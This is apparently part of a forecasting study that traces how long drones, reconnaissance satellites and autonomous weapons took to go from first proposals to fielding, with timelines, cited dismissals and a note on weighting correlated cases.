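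A drone here is an aircraft without a crew that a person steers by radio or sends along a preset course. Drones that select their own targets are a separate case. Some drones return, but those that crash into their targets are hard to tell from guided missiles. The Kettering Bug, the U.S. Army's pilotless biplane of 1918, is already on the V-1's card as a first serious proposal, and it belongs on the drone's card too. A forecaster who treats the V-1 and the drone as independent cases therefore counts some of the same evidence twice.

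### From Tesla's boat to the Kettering Bug

In 1898, Nikola Tesla steered a steel boat about four feet long by radio around an indoor pond at the Electrical Exhibition in New York's Madison Square Garden. PBS's *Remote Control* explains that each radio pulse made a canister of metal-oxide powder conduct electricity, and the current moved a disk forward one step. Each step set a different combination of propeller, rudder and lights, and the canister then flipped over to reset the powder. PBS's *Race of Robots* notes that Tesla extended the idea to vehicles of any sort. He had a workable scheme for remote control five years before the Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane.

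In *My Inventions* (1919), reprinted in Tesla Universe's *Nikola Tesla Books*, Tesla recalled that the chief patent examiner had to come to New York and watch the boat before granting the patent. When Tesla offered the invention to the government, an official in Washington burst out laughing. This is the closest the drone's history comes to a claim that the technology was impossible, but the only witness is the offended inventor, writing 21 years later. Tesla also wrote that he had advocated such machines as weapons ever since. But when a *New York Times* writer suggested in 1898 that the boat could carry dynamite, he retorted that it was not a wireless torpedo but the first of a race of robots that would do mankind's laborious work.

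The first pilotless aircraft date from the First World War. According to *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, an Air University history, Professor A. M. Low began by designing a rangefinder for Britain's coastal guns at the War Office's request, but the project soon became a radio-controlled flying bomb for attacking zeppelins and ground targets. Low demonstrated two of them to senior officers on 21 March 1917. One crashed at once, and the other flew for a while before diving at the spectators and hitting the ground about three yards from Low. The Royal Aircraft Factory's version, the Aerial Target, failed to take off in three attempts that July.

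In the United States, Elmer Sperry, a maker of gyroscopes, began work on a flying bomb in April 1915. The Navy funded him in 1917, and only one of his 12 unmanned tests succeeded, a flight of 1,000 yards. On the Army's Kettering Bug, a small impeller turned a cash-register counter, which cut the ignition and folded the wings after a set distance. On 4 October 1918 a Bug flew for 45 minutes, covered more than 60 miles in wide circles and crashed about 20 miles from its starting point. The Navy and Army programmes together had 8 successes in 36 attempts, including the Army's tests after the war.

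These machines could not fly stably. Designers of the time improved aeroplanes by trial and error, with a pilot on board to correct faults and describe them afterwards. An unmanned aircraft usually crashed, and the wreck gave little clue to the cause.

The next problem was finding the target. In October 1927 the Larynx, a British flying bomb, flew 112 miles at 193 miles per hour and came down five miles from its aiming point. The Royal Air Force later estimated an error of ten miles on a 200-mile flight in average weather. It abandoned the Larynx in 1936 because of concerns about accuracy and cost.

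### Targets, and then the TDR-1

Armed forces first made regular use of unmanned aircraft as targets. A target can stay within sight of its operator, and losing it is acceptable. In January 1933 a radio-controlled British floatplane survived two hours of anti-aircraft fire from the Royal Navy. The next month the Air Ministry ordered a cheaper model based on a training aircraft, the Tiger Moth. This model, the Queen Bee, flew under radio control in 1934, and the manufacturer had built 420 by 1943. After the head of the U.S. Navy saw one, he backed an American equivalent. Target practice with it in 1938 showed that the fleet's gunnery was very poor.

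The United States could have fielded an unmanned aircraft sooner. The U.S. Navy flew an aircraft by radio with nobody aboard in September 1924, but then made little progress because it lacked money. President Roosevelt's budget cuts stopped another attempt in 1933. Lack of money therefore accounts for about ten years of the American delay.

Lieutenant Commander Delmar Fahrney, who ran the Navy's target drones, proposed using them as weapons in 1936. Television supplied the data link this required. Air & Space magazine's *The First Drone Strike—in 1944* describes how a camera in the nose of the TDR-1 assault drone sent pictures to a five-inch screen in a torpedo bomber flying behind. A pilot in the bomber watched the screen and steered the drone into its target by radio. In March 1943 the Navy planned for 2,000 assault drones, but a year later it cut the total to 388. It had chosen a manufacturer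 outside the main aircraft industry to avoid disrupting other production, and the firm could not keep to its schedule.

One unit took TDR-1s to the Solomon Islands and launched 46 of them between 27 September and 26 October 1944. *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile* lists 29 as reaching the target, while Air & Space magazine's figures imply 31. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* lists 18 hits, about two in five of those launched. No American died in the attacks.

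The result came too late to save the programme, which Admiral Ernest King, the Navy's chief, had cancelled on 8 September, before the first of these missions. King had wanted to hold the drone back until there were enough for a large surprise attack. Admiral John Towers, who ran naval aviation, opposed mass production until the drone had proved better than existing weapons. It was almost impossible to meet both conditions. Towers also objected that the programme required $235 million and 10,000 men, 1,300 of them aviators. By 1944 Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, did not want the drone.

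Nimitz had a good reason to refuse the TDR-1, because his carriers were beating the Japanese navy without drones and each TDR-1 needed a crewed bomber to guide it. Military politics and general scepticism, the explanations given in Air & Space magazine, also played a part in the cancellation.

### Cameras over China and Vietnam

In April 1960, Ryan Aeronautical offered the Air Force a camera-carrying version of its Firebee, a jet-powered target drone. Two weeks later, on 1 May, a Soviet missile brought down an American U-2 spy plane, and the trial of its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was in the news for months. According to *Air Force UAVs* (Ehrhard, 2010), which draws on declassified documents, the Air Force then backed a $70 million project, but Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director, blocked it to protect the budget of a new crewed spy plane.

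The drone survived because the National Reconnaissance Office, a secret agency set up in 1961 to run spy satellites and aircraft, had money that Brown did not control. In February 1962 it paid Ryan a little over $1 million to modify four Firebees. The system was operational 91 days later, because Ryan only had to adapt an existing drone.

The Lightning Bug, as the Air Force later called it, flew its first mission over China on 20 August 1964, and the first seven missions brought back only two reels of film. Navigation was its lasting weakness. The drone worked out its position with a Doppler radar, whose error was about three percent of the distance flown, so it could be six miles off course after 200 miles. That hardly mattered when it photographed from 50,000 feet, but most flights after 1967 were low, and the drone had to pass within a mile of its target, often within half a mile. Until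 the ceasefire of 1973, it photographed fewer than half of its planned targets.

The drone also had no live data link for most of the war. A DC-130 transport launched it, a helicopter caught it in mid-air as it descended by parachute, and technicians developed the film, so intelligence took days to reach anyone. Early recoveries lost 40 percent of the drones, but by 1972 more than 98 percent of recoveries succeeded. That June, the Air Force fitted a television camera to help the operator steer.

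Drones were most useful where commanders would not send a crew. On 13 February 1966 one flew over North Vietnam as bait and transmitted the guidance and fuse signals of the Soviet-built missile that destroyed it. American engineers used the data to build jammers. In December 1972, when monsoon cloud covered Hanoi during the heaviest bombing of the war, drones flew 77 reconnaissance sorties and the crewed RF-4C flew 12. The drones photographed 93 percent of the targets that analysts wanted to check for damage.

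Air Force drones flew more than 3,500 combat sorties during the Vietnam War. Ryan built more than 1,000 Lightning Bugs, about 200 of which were lost in combat, and the programme cost $1.1 billion before operating expenses. Drones still flew only about three percent of American reconnaissance sorties in the war as a whole, and 12 percent in 1972. General Robert Marsh, who directed drone purchases from 1969 to 1973, called them "more of a novelty in Vietnam than any real capability."

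### Rivals, budgets and pilots

By 1972 the Air Force was running 14 of the 16 major American drone programmes, yet for the next two decades it put no new drone into regular service. Soviet air defences in Europe were far denser than North Vietnam's. Arms control agreements virtually ruled out drones that carried weapons, and air traffic rules made it hard to fly any drone outside a war zone.

Satellites hurt the drone programs most, because they could photograph China and the Soviet Union without breaking international law or risking a pilot. Compass Arrow, a purpose-built successor to the Lightning Bug, was due in 18 months for $35 million but took five years and $250 million. President Nixon stopped flights over China in July 1971, and Compass Arrow never flew a mission. In 1974 the National Reconnaissance Office, the drones' richest sponsor, gave up all its aircraft, with and without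 pilots.

Ehrhard rejects the popular explanation that the pilots in charge of the Air Force caused the delay because they did not want to be replaced. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big UAV Lie, Demolished* presents his study as a complete refutation, and he does have good evidence. General Curtis LeMay, a bomber pilot, backed the 1960 project. When LeMay told General John Ryan to go and see the secret drones, Ryan flew to Florida, touched one, said he could now go home, and left. A few years later, having depended on drones in Vietnam, Ryan expanded their development as Air Force chief of staff.

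But Ehrhard also reports that in 1962 the head of Tactical Air Command "wanted no part of unmanned aircraft." Robert Gates, a former CIA director, complained in 2008 that the Air Force had refused in 1992 to share the cost of an unmanned aircraft. Ehrhard was advising the Air Force chief of staff when he published, and his publisher was an institute founded by the Air Force Association, so his verdict on the service calls for some caution. His budget figures are harder to dismiss. Pilots' preferences may explain particular refusals, but they don't explain why satellites took over the work or why Compass Arrow cost seven times its original price.

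Israel avoided most of these difficulties by using drones as decoys, which need little accuracy and do not have to return. In the 1973 war its air force flew American target drones towards Egyptian missile batteries, whose crews took them for attacking aircraft and switched on their radars. Missiles that home in on radar signals followed just behind. Israel did the same with its own decoys in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley in 1982, and the United States sent 40 target drones towards Baghdad in the first two days of the 1991 Gulf War.

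The Predator began as Amber, a drone that the Israeli engineer Abraham Karem designed for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. In June 1988 Amber flew for nearly 40 hours at more than 25,000 feet. By then Congress, annoyed by the number of separate drone projects, had frozen their funds and put them all under one office. The Navy lost interest and the project ended. Karem's company was close to bankruptcy when a larger firm bought his designs. That firm was already building a simpler version under a contract with Turkey when war in Bosnia created a sudden demand, so the CIA could get it quickly.

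The Predator was an enlarged version with satellite navigation and a satellite link, both of which earlier drones had lacked. The navigation gave it an accurate position at low cost, and the link let a distant operator see through its camera and steer it beyond the horizon. It reached Bosnia in the mid-1990s and had flown more than 6,600 combat hours by 2001 without firing a weapon. In October 2001 a Predator fired a Hellfire missile in Afghanistan, the type's first armed strike. By 2008, according to Gates, then defence secretary, the United States had more than 5,000 drones, 25 times as many as in 2001.

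### Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine have since made the drone a mass weapon. Most of the drones Ukraine makes are small first-person-view (FPV) models. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from a camera in the drone's nose, and usually flies the drone into its target. The TDR-1 used the same method in 1944, but its pilot needed a bomber alongside, which FPV pilots do not. The camera, radio and motors now use parts mass-produced for consumer goods.

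In July 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). At that rate Ukraine makes more drones in an hour than Ryan built Lightning Bugs during the Vietnam War, although most of Ukraine's drones are small enough to carry by hand. Zelensky also recalled that people had doubted his first pledge, of one million a year.

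РБК-Україна's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів*, a Ukrainian news report of 27 November 2026, puts Ukraine's FPV drone output for the year at 8 to 9 million, which fits Zelensky's total. It also credits the number of drones with changing Russian assaults, which used to involve groups of 30 to 50 people. Ukraine makes far fewer long-range drones. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts August output at about 300 a day, a rate of some 110,000 a year.

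These figures come from a country at war that has reasons to impress its allies and its enemy, and some of them are distorted when others report them. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that deliveries to the ministry's procurement agency were almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025. That is a rise of about 270 percent, not 370, and it measures deliveries to one buyer, not national production.

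### Doubters and enthusiasts

After the official who laughed in 1898, hardly anyone with relevant expertise called the drone impossible. Experts doubted that it would be useful or reliable, and they were mostly right about the machines they saw. Lieutenant T. W. Wilkinson, who watched Sperry's system fly in 1916, thought it of "doubtful military value" against cities and forts because it could not hit a chosen point. The V-1, the German flying bomb of 1944, still had that fault. Three of the four members of an Army board reported against flying bombs in 1917, and the fourth, Charles Kettering, got the contract to build one. Towers and Nimitz judged the TDR-1 against carrier aircraft, which were better. The foreword to Clark's *Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicles* fairly describes the results of about sixty years of American experiments as "decidedly mixed".

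The enthusiasts were worse at predicting timing. In 1918 Colonel Bion Arnold, who supervised the Bug for the Army, predicted that 10,000 to 100,000 of them would be produced. Major General George Squier, the Army's chief signal officer, compared the weapon to the invention of gunpowder. In 1956 Major General David Baker told industrialists that crewed combat aircraft would become obsolete except for certain missions.

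At the end of the Second World War, General Henry Arnold made the best-known forecast, that the next war might be fought "by airplanes with no men in them at all" (quoted in Whiteman Air Force Base's *Evolution of airpower*). Arnold, who commanded the Army Air Forces, had watched the Bug's wandering flight in 1918, and in 1944 his staff packed worn-out bombers with explosives and flew them by automatic pilot. That year he also set up the scientific group under Theodore von Kármán that wrote the first military forecast of science and technology, as Daso (1997) recounts in *Architects of American Air Supremacy*.

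Crewed aircraft fought the next war, in Korea, and nearly all of the air war in Vietnam. Arnold had said only that the next war "may" be fought by pilotless aircraft, and the war in Ukraine has partly borne him out about eighty years later. He had also turned down a chance to act on the idea in October 1944, when the Navy offered him its entire TDR-1 drone programme, including equipment and personnel.

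### One year or eighty

| Field | Drone |
|---|---|
| Technology | An aircraft without a crew that a person steers by radio or sends along a preset course |
| First fiction | No agreed candidate |
| First serious proposal | Tesla's patent for remote control, 1898; Hewitt and Sperry's flying bomb, 1915 |
| First funded programme | British War Office, during the First World War; U.S. Navy, 1917 |
| First working test | Navy–Sperry flying bomb, March 1918 |
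| First fielding | Queen Bee as a target, about 1934; TDR-1 in combat, 1944; Lightning Bug over China, 1964 |
| Wide use | United States, 2000s; Ukraine, 2020s, at millions a year |
| Main dismissals | Wilkinson, 1916 (accuracy); Towers, 1942 (cost, no proof of advantage); Nimitz, 1944 (no need) |
| Funding | Repeatedly interrupted, notably in the 1920s, after 1944, in the 1970s and in the late 1980s |
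| War or peace | Wars produced the surges, and most programmes lapsed soon afterwards |

Counting from 1917, when the U.S. Navy funded Sperry, the lag depends almost entirely on the event that ends it.

| End date | Event | Years from 1917 | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1918 | Unmanned aircraft flies 1,000 yards | 1 | Stable flight and aim |
| 1934 | Queen Bee flies as a target | 17 | A view from the aircraft |
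| September 1944 | TDR-1 attacks in the Solomons | 27 | Reliability; control without a bomber nearby |
| August 1964 | Lightning Bug over China | 47 | Accurate navigation; live pictures |
| October 2001 | Armed Predator strike | 84 | Low price |
| July 2026 | Ukraine reports 10 million a year | 109 | |

The one-year figure comes from a test, and the Army had not issued the Bug to any combat unit when the war ended. Fielding can be just as quick if measured from a late starting point. The Queen Bee took about a year from contract to flight and the Lightning Bug only 91 days, and both were converted from aircraft that already flew.

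The right end date depends on the question. It is 1918 for judging whether an expert was wrong to call pilotless flight impossible, 2001 for finding when drones began to take over attacks that had needed a crew, and the 2020s for planning around a change in how armies fight. The best date for comparing the drone with the missiles is 1964, when the Lightning Bug began almost eleven years of combat missions. The TDR-1 technically meets the definition, but it served for only a month, in a programme that the Navy had already cancelled.

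## Satellite reconnaissance

Reconnaissance satellites, which took over the drones' work in the 1970s, first returned film in August 1960, ten months after the Atlas missile went on alert. The dates are close because both systems depended on the same new rockets.

### From a brick moon to Project Feed Back

Edward Everett Hale's "The Brick Moon" (1869) is usually cited as the first fictional precursor. Its characters build a hollow brick sphere to help sailors find their longitude, and it is launched by accident with people on board. Bowen (1964), in *An Air Force History of Space Activities*, credits Jules Verne with putting fictional space travel on a rational basis. Verne's *From the Earth to the Moon* (1865) has a crewed shell fired from a giant gun. Hale is the better match because his moon is a satellite with a practical use, but neither writer imagined a spy satellite.

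Hermann Oberth's 1923 book, also cited on the V-2's card, proposed permanent stations in orbit. Their crews would watch the ground through telescopes and warn ships of icebergs, and he thought the stations would have strategic value. Oberth had identified the right kind of rocket, but no one could yet build one large enough.

Lieutenant Robert Haviland of the U.S. Navy's Bureau of Aeronautics made the first satellite proposal based on an existing rocket, after reading a British report on the V-2. On 10 August 1945 he sent his superiors a nine-page memorandum arguing that clustered rockets, fired in stages, could put a satellite in orbit to relay messages, help with mapping and watch the weather.

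A Navy committee took up the idea that October but chose a single-stage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen, partly to avoid lighting engines at high altitude. In the design that North American Aviation submitted in 1946, propellant made up 89,000 of the rocket's 101,400 pounds, or about 88 percent, so the shell had to be very light. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory reminded the Navy that a two-stage rocket would need only about 70 percent propellant in each stage. No single-stage rocket has ever put a satellite into orbit, so Haviland's first memorandum has a better claim to be the first serious proposal than the studies that followed it.

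The Navy asked the Army Air Forces to share the cost. General Curtis LeMay refused and gave Project RAND, a research group then inside Douglas Aircraft, three weeks to produce a separate study. RAND's *Preliminary Design of an Experimental World-Circling Spaceship* (1946) found the project feasible and observed that an enemy without similar technology could not shoot such a vehicle down. Nine months later James Lipp, who ran RAND's missile work, asked readers to imagine the "consternation and admiration" if another country launched a satellite first. Americans reacted much that way when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik ten years later.

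Interest in satellites did not bring funding. According to the abstract of *U.S. satellite proposals, 1945-49*, the board that coordinated Army and Navy aviation recommended in 1946 that the services continue their studies separately. Bowen finds that nobody worked on designing or building a rocket engine for satellites between 1946 and 1954. When a satellite began to look imminent in 1954 and 1955, the services turned to the engines that the missile programme was already producing.

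RAND's *Utility of a Satellite Vehicle for Reconnaissance* (Lipp, Salter and Wehner, 1951) meanwhile examined a satellite that would send television pictures of the ground to receiving stations. It found that the satellite's usefulness would depend mostly on television, communications and electrical power. In March 1954, RAND's final report on the subject, Project Feed Back, urged the Air Force to build a reconnaissance satellite, a month after the Teapot committee had recommended a full-speed missile programme.

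The Air Force hired Lockheed in October 1956 to develop the satellite, under the name WS-117L. Drew Ex Machina's *The First Discoverer Missions* (2019) reports that the work went slowly through 1957 while newspapers wrote about a secret "Big Brother" in the sky. After Sputnik, President Eisenhower's administration reorganised the project. In February 1958 he approved CORONA, a simpler satellite that the CIA and the Air Force would run together in secret. It would drop its film back to Earth instead of transmitting pictures. The government publicly called it Discoverer and said its purpose was scientific research.

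### How a picture got home

CORONA's first stage was a Thor, an Air Force missile with a range of about 1,500 nautical miles. A Thor alone reached somewhat more than half of orbital speed. The Agena, an upper stage built by Lockheed, supplied the rest. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Discoverer 14 changed the face of reconnaissance* gives the final speed as more than 17,000 miles per hour. The rocket flew south from California into an orbit that passed near both poles. The Earth turned about 24 degrees beneath the satellite during each 95-minute orbit, so successive passes crossed different strips of the Soviet Union.

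The next problem was keeping the camera pointed at the ground. The early plan was to spin the satellite for stability, like a rifle bullet, and take pictures only when the camera swept past the ground. According to Military Wiki's *KH-4B Corona satellite*, the camera company Itek proposed stabilizing the satellite on all three axes, which kept the lens facing down the whole time.

The camera had a 24-inch lens and at first operated from roughly 100 miles up. Its image was about 264,000 times smaller than the ground, so a mark a thousandth of an inch wide on the film covered 22 feet. On film from the U-2's main camera, which had a 36-inch lens and flew at about 70,000 feet, the same mark covered just under two feet.

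The satellite wound its exposed film onto a reel in a capsule at its nose. To return the film, the Agena tilted and released the capsule, and a small rocket on the capsule slowed it enough to drop into the atmosphere. A heat shield protected the film. The satellite covered nearly five miles every second, so firing the rocket ten seconds late would move the landing point by almost fifty miles.

In the last step, according to David Darling's *Corona satellite*, the capsule opened its parachutes over the Pacific and an aircraft caught it in mid-air with a trailing, trapeze-like snare. Air Force crews had already used the method in 1956 to recover cameras that had drifted across the Soviet Union under balloons.

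The launch rocket and much of the re-entry technology came from ballistic missiles. General Electric, which made the capsule, also made nose cones for missile warheads. Pointing the satellite and handling film in a vacuum were new problems.

### Twelve failures

*Corona Comes in From the Cold*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, covers the troubles up to early 1960, and the rest of the sequence is well established.

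| Discoverer flight | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| I | February 1959 | No camera; probably fell near the South Pole |
| II | April 1959 | No camera; capsule came down on the wrong side of the planet |
| III and IV | June 1959 | Agena gave too little thrust to reach orbit |
| V and VI | August 1959 | Capsules lost; parts of the re-entry system were too cold |
| VII and VIII | November 1959 | Faults in the satellite and camera |
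| IX and X | February 1960 | Neither reached orbit; Discoverer X was destroyed in flight |
| XI | April 1960 | Camera worked; capsule lost on the way down |
| XII | June 1960 | Did not reach orbit |
| XIII | 10 August 1960 | No camera; Navy recovered the capsule from the sea |
| XIV | 18 August 1960 | Aircraft caught the film the next day |

The number of failures depends on what counts as an attempt. David Darling counts twelve failed launches before Discoverer XIII. According to an account from the time, held by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), Discoverer I spent almost two weeks in a near-polar orbit, which would leave eleven. Only eight of the twelve carried a camera. On any count, at least five never reached orbit, so the shared rocket was unreliable. Several of the rest failed at tasks that no missile had to perform.

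Eisenhower and Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, began to ask questions about CORONA in the summer of 1959, but they kept the programme going. Convair's 1948 missile had been given only three flights, but there was a stronger case for giving CORONA money and patience. American flights over the Soviet Union ended when Francis Gary Powers's U-2 was lost on 1 May 1960, and the United States got no new photographs of the Soviet interior for the next 110 days.

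### One satellite against 24 flights

Discoverer XIV returned 3,000 feet of film covering more than 1,650,000 square miles of Soviet territory, about a fifth of the country. Aviation Week's *CIA Reveals Details* reports that this exceeded the combined coverage of 24 U-2 flights over four years, so the average U-2 flight must have photographed under 70,000 square miles.

The satellite was better than the U-2 for searching. Its first film showed 64 Soviet airfields and 26 anti-aircraft missile sites, many of which no aircraft had photographed. But Historic Wings (2013) points out that U-2 film was much sharper, which agrees with the arithmetic above, and analysts who wanted to measure one of those missiles would still have preferred a U-2 picture. David Darling's stronger claim, that the satellite's images were more valuable than everything the U-2 had produced, is therefore doubtful.

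The next flight, on 13 September, failed when its capsule sank before anyone could retrieve it. CORONA became more reliable and ran until 1972, returning more than 800,000 images. The Soviet Union had a working photographic satellite by 1962, launched on a rocket developed from the R-7 missile.

### What Woolley and Wilson were talking about

Richard Woolley, Britain's new Astronomer Royal, gave the best-known dismissal in January 1956. Answering a journalist's questions about flying saucers and trips to the Moon, he called "all this writing about space travel" "utter bilge" and added that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, Mike Dworetsky of University College London corrected the popular version, which has the Astronomer Royal declaring that "space travel is bunk" a few weeks before Sputnik in 1957.

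A report from that week supports the correction. Pharos (1956), a columnist in *The Spectator*, wrote that Woolley was attacking talk of "interplanetary travel" at London Airport. In the longer quotation in Watson's *Reaching for the Stars*, Woolley doubted that anyone would ever pay for such a thing, and thought astronomers would learn more if they spent the same sum on telescopes. He was wrong that nobody would pay but close on the price, since the United States spent about $25 billion on the Apollo Moon programme and about $30 billion on the Korean War.

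According to Dworetsky, Woolley knew that scientists planned to launch small satellites within two years. His remark therefore did not deny that satellites were possible, nor did it address photographing the ground from one. But in 1936, the same year Walter Dornberger drew up the plan for the V-2, Woolley had dismissed rocket flight into space as "essentially impracticable" in a book review in *Nature*. That dismissal rested on engineering grounds, so it belongs on the card more than his famous remark does.

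In *Richard van der Riet Woolley 1906-1986*, McCrea thinks the airport remark should be forgotten because Woolley made it after a delayed 36-hour flight, but he blames Woolley's later obstinacy for holding back British space science. Some contemporaries already thought Woolley out of date. In *Going Up*, published in The Spectator in 1957, four months before Sputnik, a reviewer who belonged to the British Interplanetary Society put him in a "crackpot fringe".

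In October 1957 Charles Wilson, the outgoing American defence secretary, played down Sputnik's military importance and called it "a neat scientific trick" ("a nice technical trick" in Time's *Defense*). The satellite, a metal ball with a radio transmitter and no camera, was militarily useless, but the rocket that launched it was the R-7 intercontinental missile. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) records the rocket under its Western name, the SS-6.

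Eisenhower made a similar separation in public, calling satellites and missiles "related only indirectly" (American Presidency Project, *The President's News Conference*, 1957). That was true of the American scientific satellite, Vanguard, which his administration had deliberately kept apart from the missile programme, but not of the Soviet one. At the same conference, according to Time, he conceded that the thrust of the Soviet rocket was important.

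In private the administration took satellites seriously. Wilson's own department had been paying Lockheed for nearly a year to develop one for reconnaissance. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that Eisenhower asked on 11 November whether a single official would run "the reconnaissance satellite" and related research. In October Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, had pointed out to him that the Russians had unintentionally helped to establish a right to fly satellites over other countries. Officials had good reason to appear uninterested in satellites because they were protecting a secret one. A forecaster who collects only their public remarks will therefore mistake them for sceptics of a system they were buying.

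In Menzies Virtual Museum's *Modern Science and Civilization*, Robert Menzies, Australia's prime minister, worries that satellites might let "distant targets" be "clearly seen and accurately attacked". The closest thing to an expert denial is a 1955 Russian statement that a polar orbit was all but impossible. CORONA needed such an orbit, but the NRO's account gives no speaker or exact words, so the statement cannot be scored.

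### One rocket, two cases

| Field | Reconnaissance satellite (years to August 1960) |
|---|---|
| Technology | A satellite that photographs the ground and returns pictures that intelligence analysts can use |
| First fiction | Hale, 1869 (91); a satellite, but for navigation |
| First serious proposal | Haviland, 1945 (15); Oberth's crewed station, 1923 (37) |
| First funded programme | Lockheed contract, October 1956 (4) |
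| Full commitment | CORONA, February 1958 (2½) |
| First working test | Discoverer XIV, August 1960 |
| First fielding | The same flight |
| Wide use | 1960s |
| Main dismissals | None about reconnaissance; Woolley on space flight, 1936 and 1956 |
| Funding | Paper studies until 1956, slow until 1958, then steady |
| War or peace | Peace, with a rival programme |

The test and the fielding have the same date because analysts used the first film that came back. This stretches the definition of fielding slightly, since no military unit received a satellite.

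The 15-year lag from Haviland's memorandum adds little independent support to the 14-year lag from von Kármán's report to Atlas. A satellite 150 miles up needs a speed of about 4.8 miles per second, only a tenth more than Ridenour's figure for a 6,000-mile missile, and the lack of a large, efficient rocket engine held up both projects for most of the 15 years.

Once the engine existed, the remaining work went quickly. Thor first flew successfully in September 1957, and film came back from orbit less than three years later. It took the Army even less time to adapt Jupiter-C, a rocket it had built to test missile nose cones. NASA's *Dwight D Eisenhower and a Nose Cone* dates the order to prepare it for a satellite launch to 8 November 1957. Explorer 1, the first American satellite, reached orbit 84 days later, on 31 January 1958.

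These short figures leave out work done in parallel. RAND had studied reconnaissance satellites for years, and Lockheed was already developing the Agena when Thor first flew. A shared component shortens the remaining lag most when someone has prepared the other parts. Still, a forecaster in 1954 who applied the Teapot committee's six-year estimate for the missile to the satellite would have been almost exactly right.

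Statisticians have a simple correction for overlapping evidence. If *n* cases are all correlated with one another to the same degree *r*, they carry about as much information about the average as this many independent cases:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

If the missile and the satellite have a correlation of 0.8, an illustrative guess, the two together count as 2 ÷ 1.8, or about 1.1, independent cases. Adding two more weapons that waited for the same engine would raise the total only to about 1.2. Even if listed separately, the missile and the satellite should therefore get little more weight together than a single case.

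Cases can also depend on each other as rivals. By taking over the drone's work, the satellite lengthened the drone's lag.

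## Automatic sentries and weapons that choose their targets

In 1943 the American and German navies began using torpedoes that steered themselves towards the sound of propellers. By December 2026 there was no confirmed case of an army fielding a gun on land that shoots at people without a human making the decision. Some writers call the torpedo an autonomous weapon and others reserve the term for the gun, so the time an automatic sentry took to go from fiction to the field depends heavily on the definition.

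An attack has four functions: detecting that something is there, identifying what it is and whose side it is on, deciding to attack it, and firing, which means releasing the weapon or, if it is already in motion, steering it to the target. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, told a podcast from CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, that the technology is "changing where the human is involved."

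The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts a weapon as autonomous if, once a person has activated it, it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The user does not choose the specific target or the exact time and place. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reprints that definition beside an article by the journalist James Vincent, who observes that a land mine fits a similar definition. Zachary Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, also requires a fully autonomous weapon to move by itself, which excludes both mines and turrets.

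### Claws, corridors and a dropped gun

Philip K. Dick's story "Second Variety" (1953) is the usual starting point in fiction. Underground factories make "claws", small bladed robots that hunt soldiers on their own. Troops on the side that built them wear a radiation tab that keeps the claws away. The machines then start designing models that pass for a wounded soldier or a lost child.

James Cameron shot scenes for *Aliens* (1986) in which tripod-mounted guns fire at whatever comes down a corridor. The cinema release left these scenes out, and a later edition restored them. In *RoboCop* (1987), a security robot orders an executive to drop his pistol and shoots him after he does.

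All three stories depend on how a weapon distinguishes its targets from people it should not shoot. Dick's soldiers carry a badge that identifies them, the guns in *Aliens* stand where nothing friendly will come, and the robot in *RoboCop* cannot recognise a surrender. Designers of real sentries have mostly relied on location, as in *Aliens*.

### Weapons that finish the attack

The U.S. Navy's Mark 24, nicknamed FIDO, was a torpedo that airmen dropped near a diving submarine they had already seen and chosen to attack. Microphones around its body picked up propeller noise, and it turned towards the louder side. Work began in late 1941, and airmen first used it in combat in May 1943, about a year and a half later.

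Germany's Zaunkönig torpedo, which U-boats first fired at convoy escorts in September 1943, homed on propeller noise and could not distinguish its target from other vessels, including the U-boat that launched it. Crews therefore dived or went quiet after firing, and within weeks the Allies were towing noisemakers behind their ships to draw the torpedoes away.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the U.S. Navy installed on its first ship in 1980, automates more of the work. In automatic mode, its computer checks whether an approaching object is fast enough to be a missile and whether its course threatens the ship, and fires the gun if both are true. A missile flying at 700 miles per hour covers the last mile in about five seconds, too fast for a person to approve each burst. The crew decides whether to switch on automatic mode, and either choice can be a mistake. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles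 killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark*, whose Phalanx was not in automatic mode. In February 1991 the frigate *Jarrett* had its Phalanx in automatic mode when the gun fired at decoy strips released by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the *Missouri*.

Israel's Harpy, a pilotless aircraft developed in the 1980s, circles for up to nine hours, detects signals from anti-aircraft radars and dives on any radar it finds. Its makers call it autonomous. Almost nothing else emits those signals, and Kallenborn points out in Vincent's article that a child walking down the street does not have a powerful radar in a backpack, so the Harpy identifies targets fairly safely.

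### Strategic Computing

On land, soldiers, farmers and animals move through the same space, and none of them emits a signal that a weapon can easily use to identify them. In the early 1980s Bart Everett, an American naval officer, built ROBART I, a robot that could patrol a house and detect intruders but not act against them. A Colorado firm, Robot Defense Systems, built the Prowler, a six-wheeled patrol vehicle that could carry machine guns, but it never entered service. Everett's later work contributed to an unarmed patrol vehicle that began guarding the nuclear test site in Nevada in 2010, about thirty years after his first robot.

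DARPA's Strategic Computing plan of October 1983 was far more ambitious. It called for $600 million over five years to build machines that could see, reason and understand speech. The planned showcases were a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots, and software to help the Navy manage a battle. The plan's introduction described future land, sea and air vehicles that would carry out reconnaissance and attack missions entirely by themselves.

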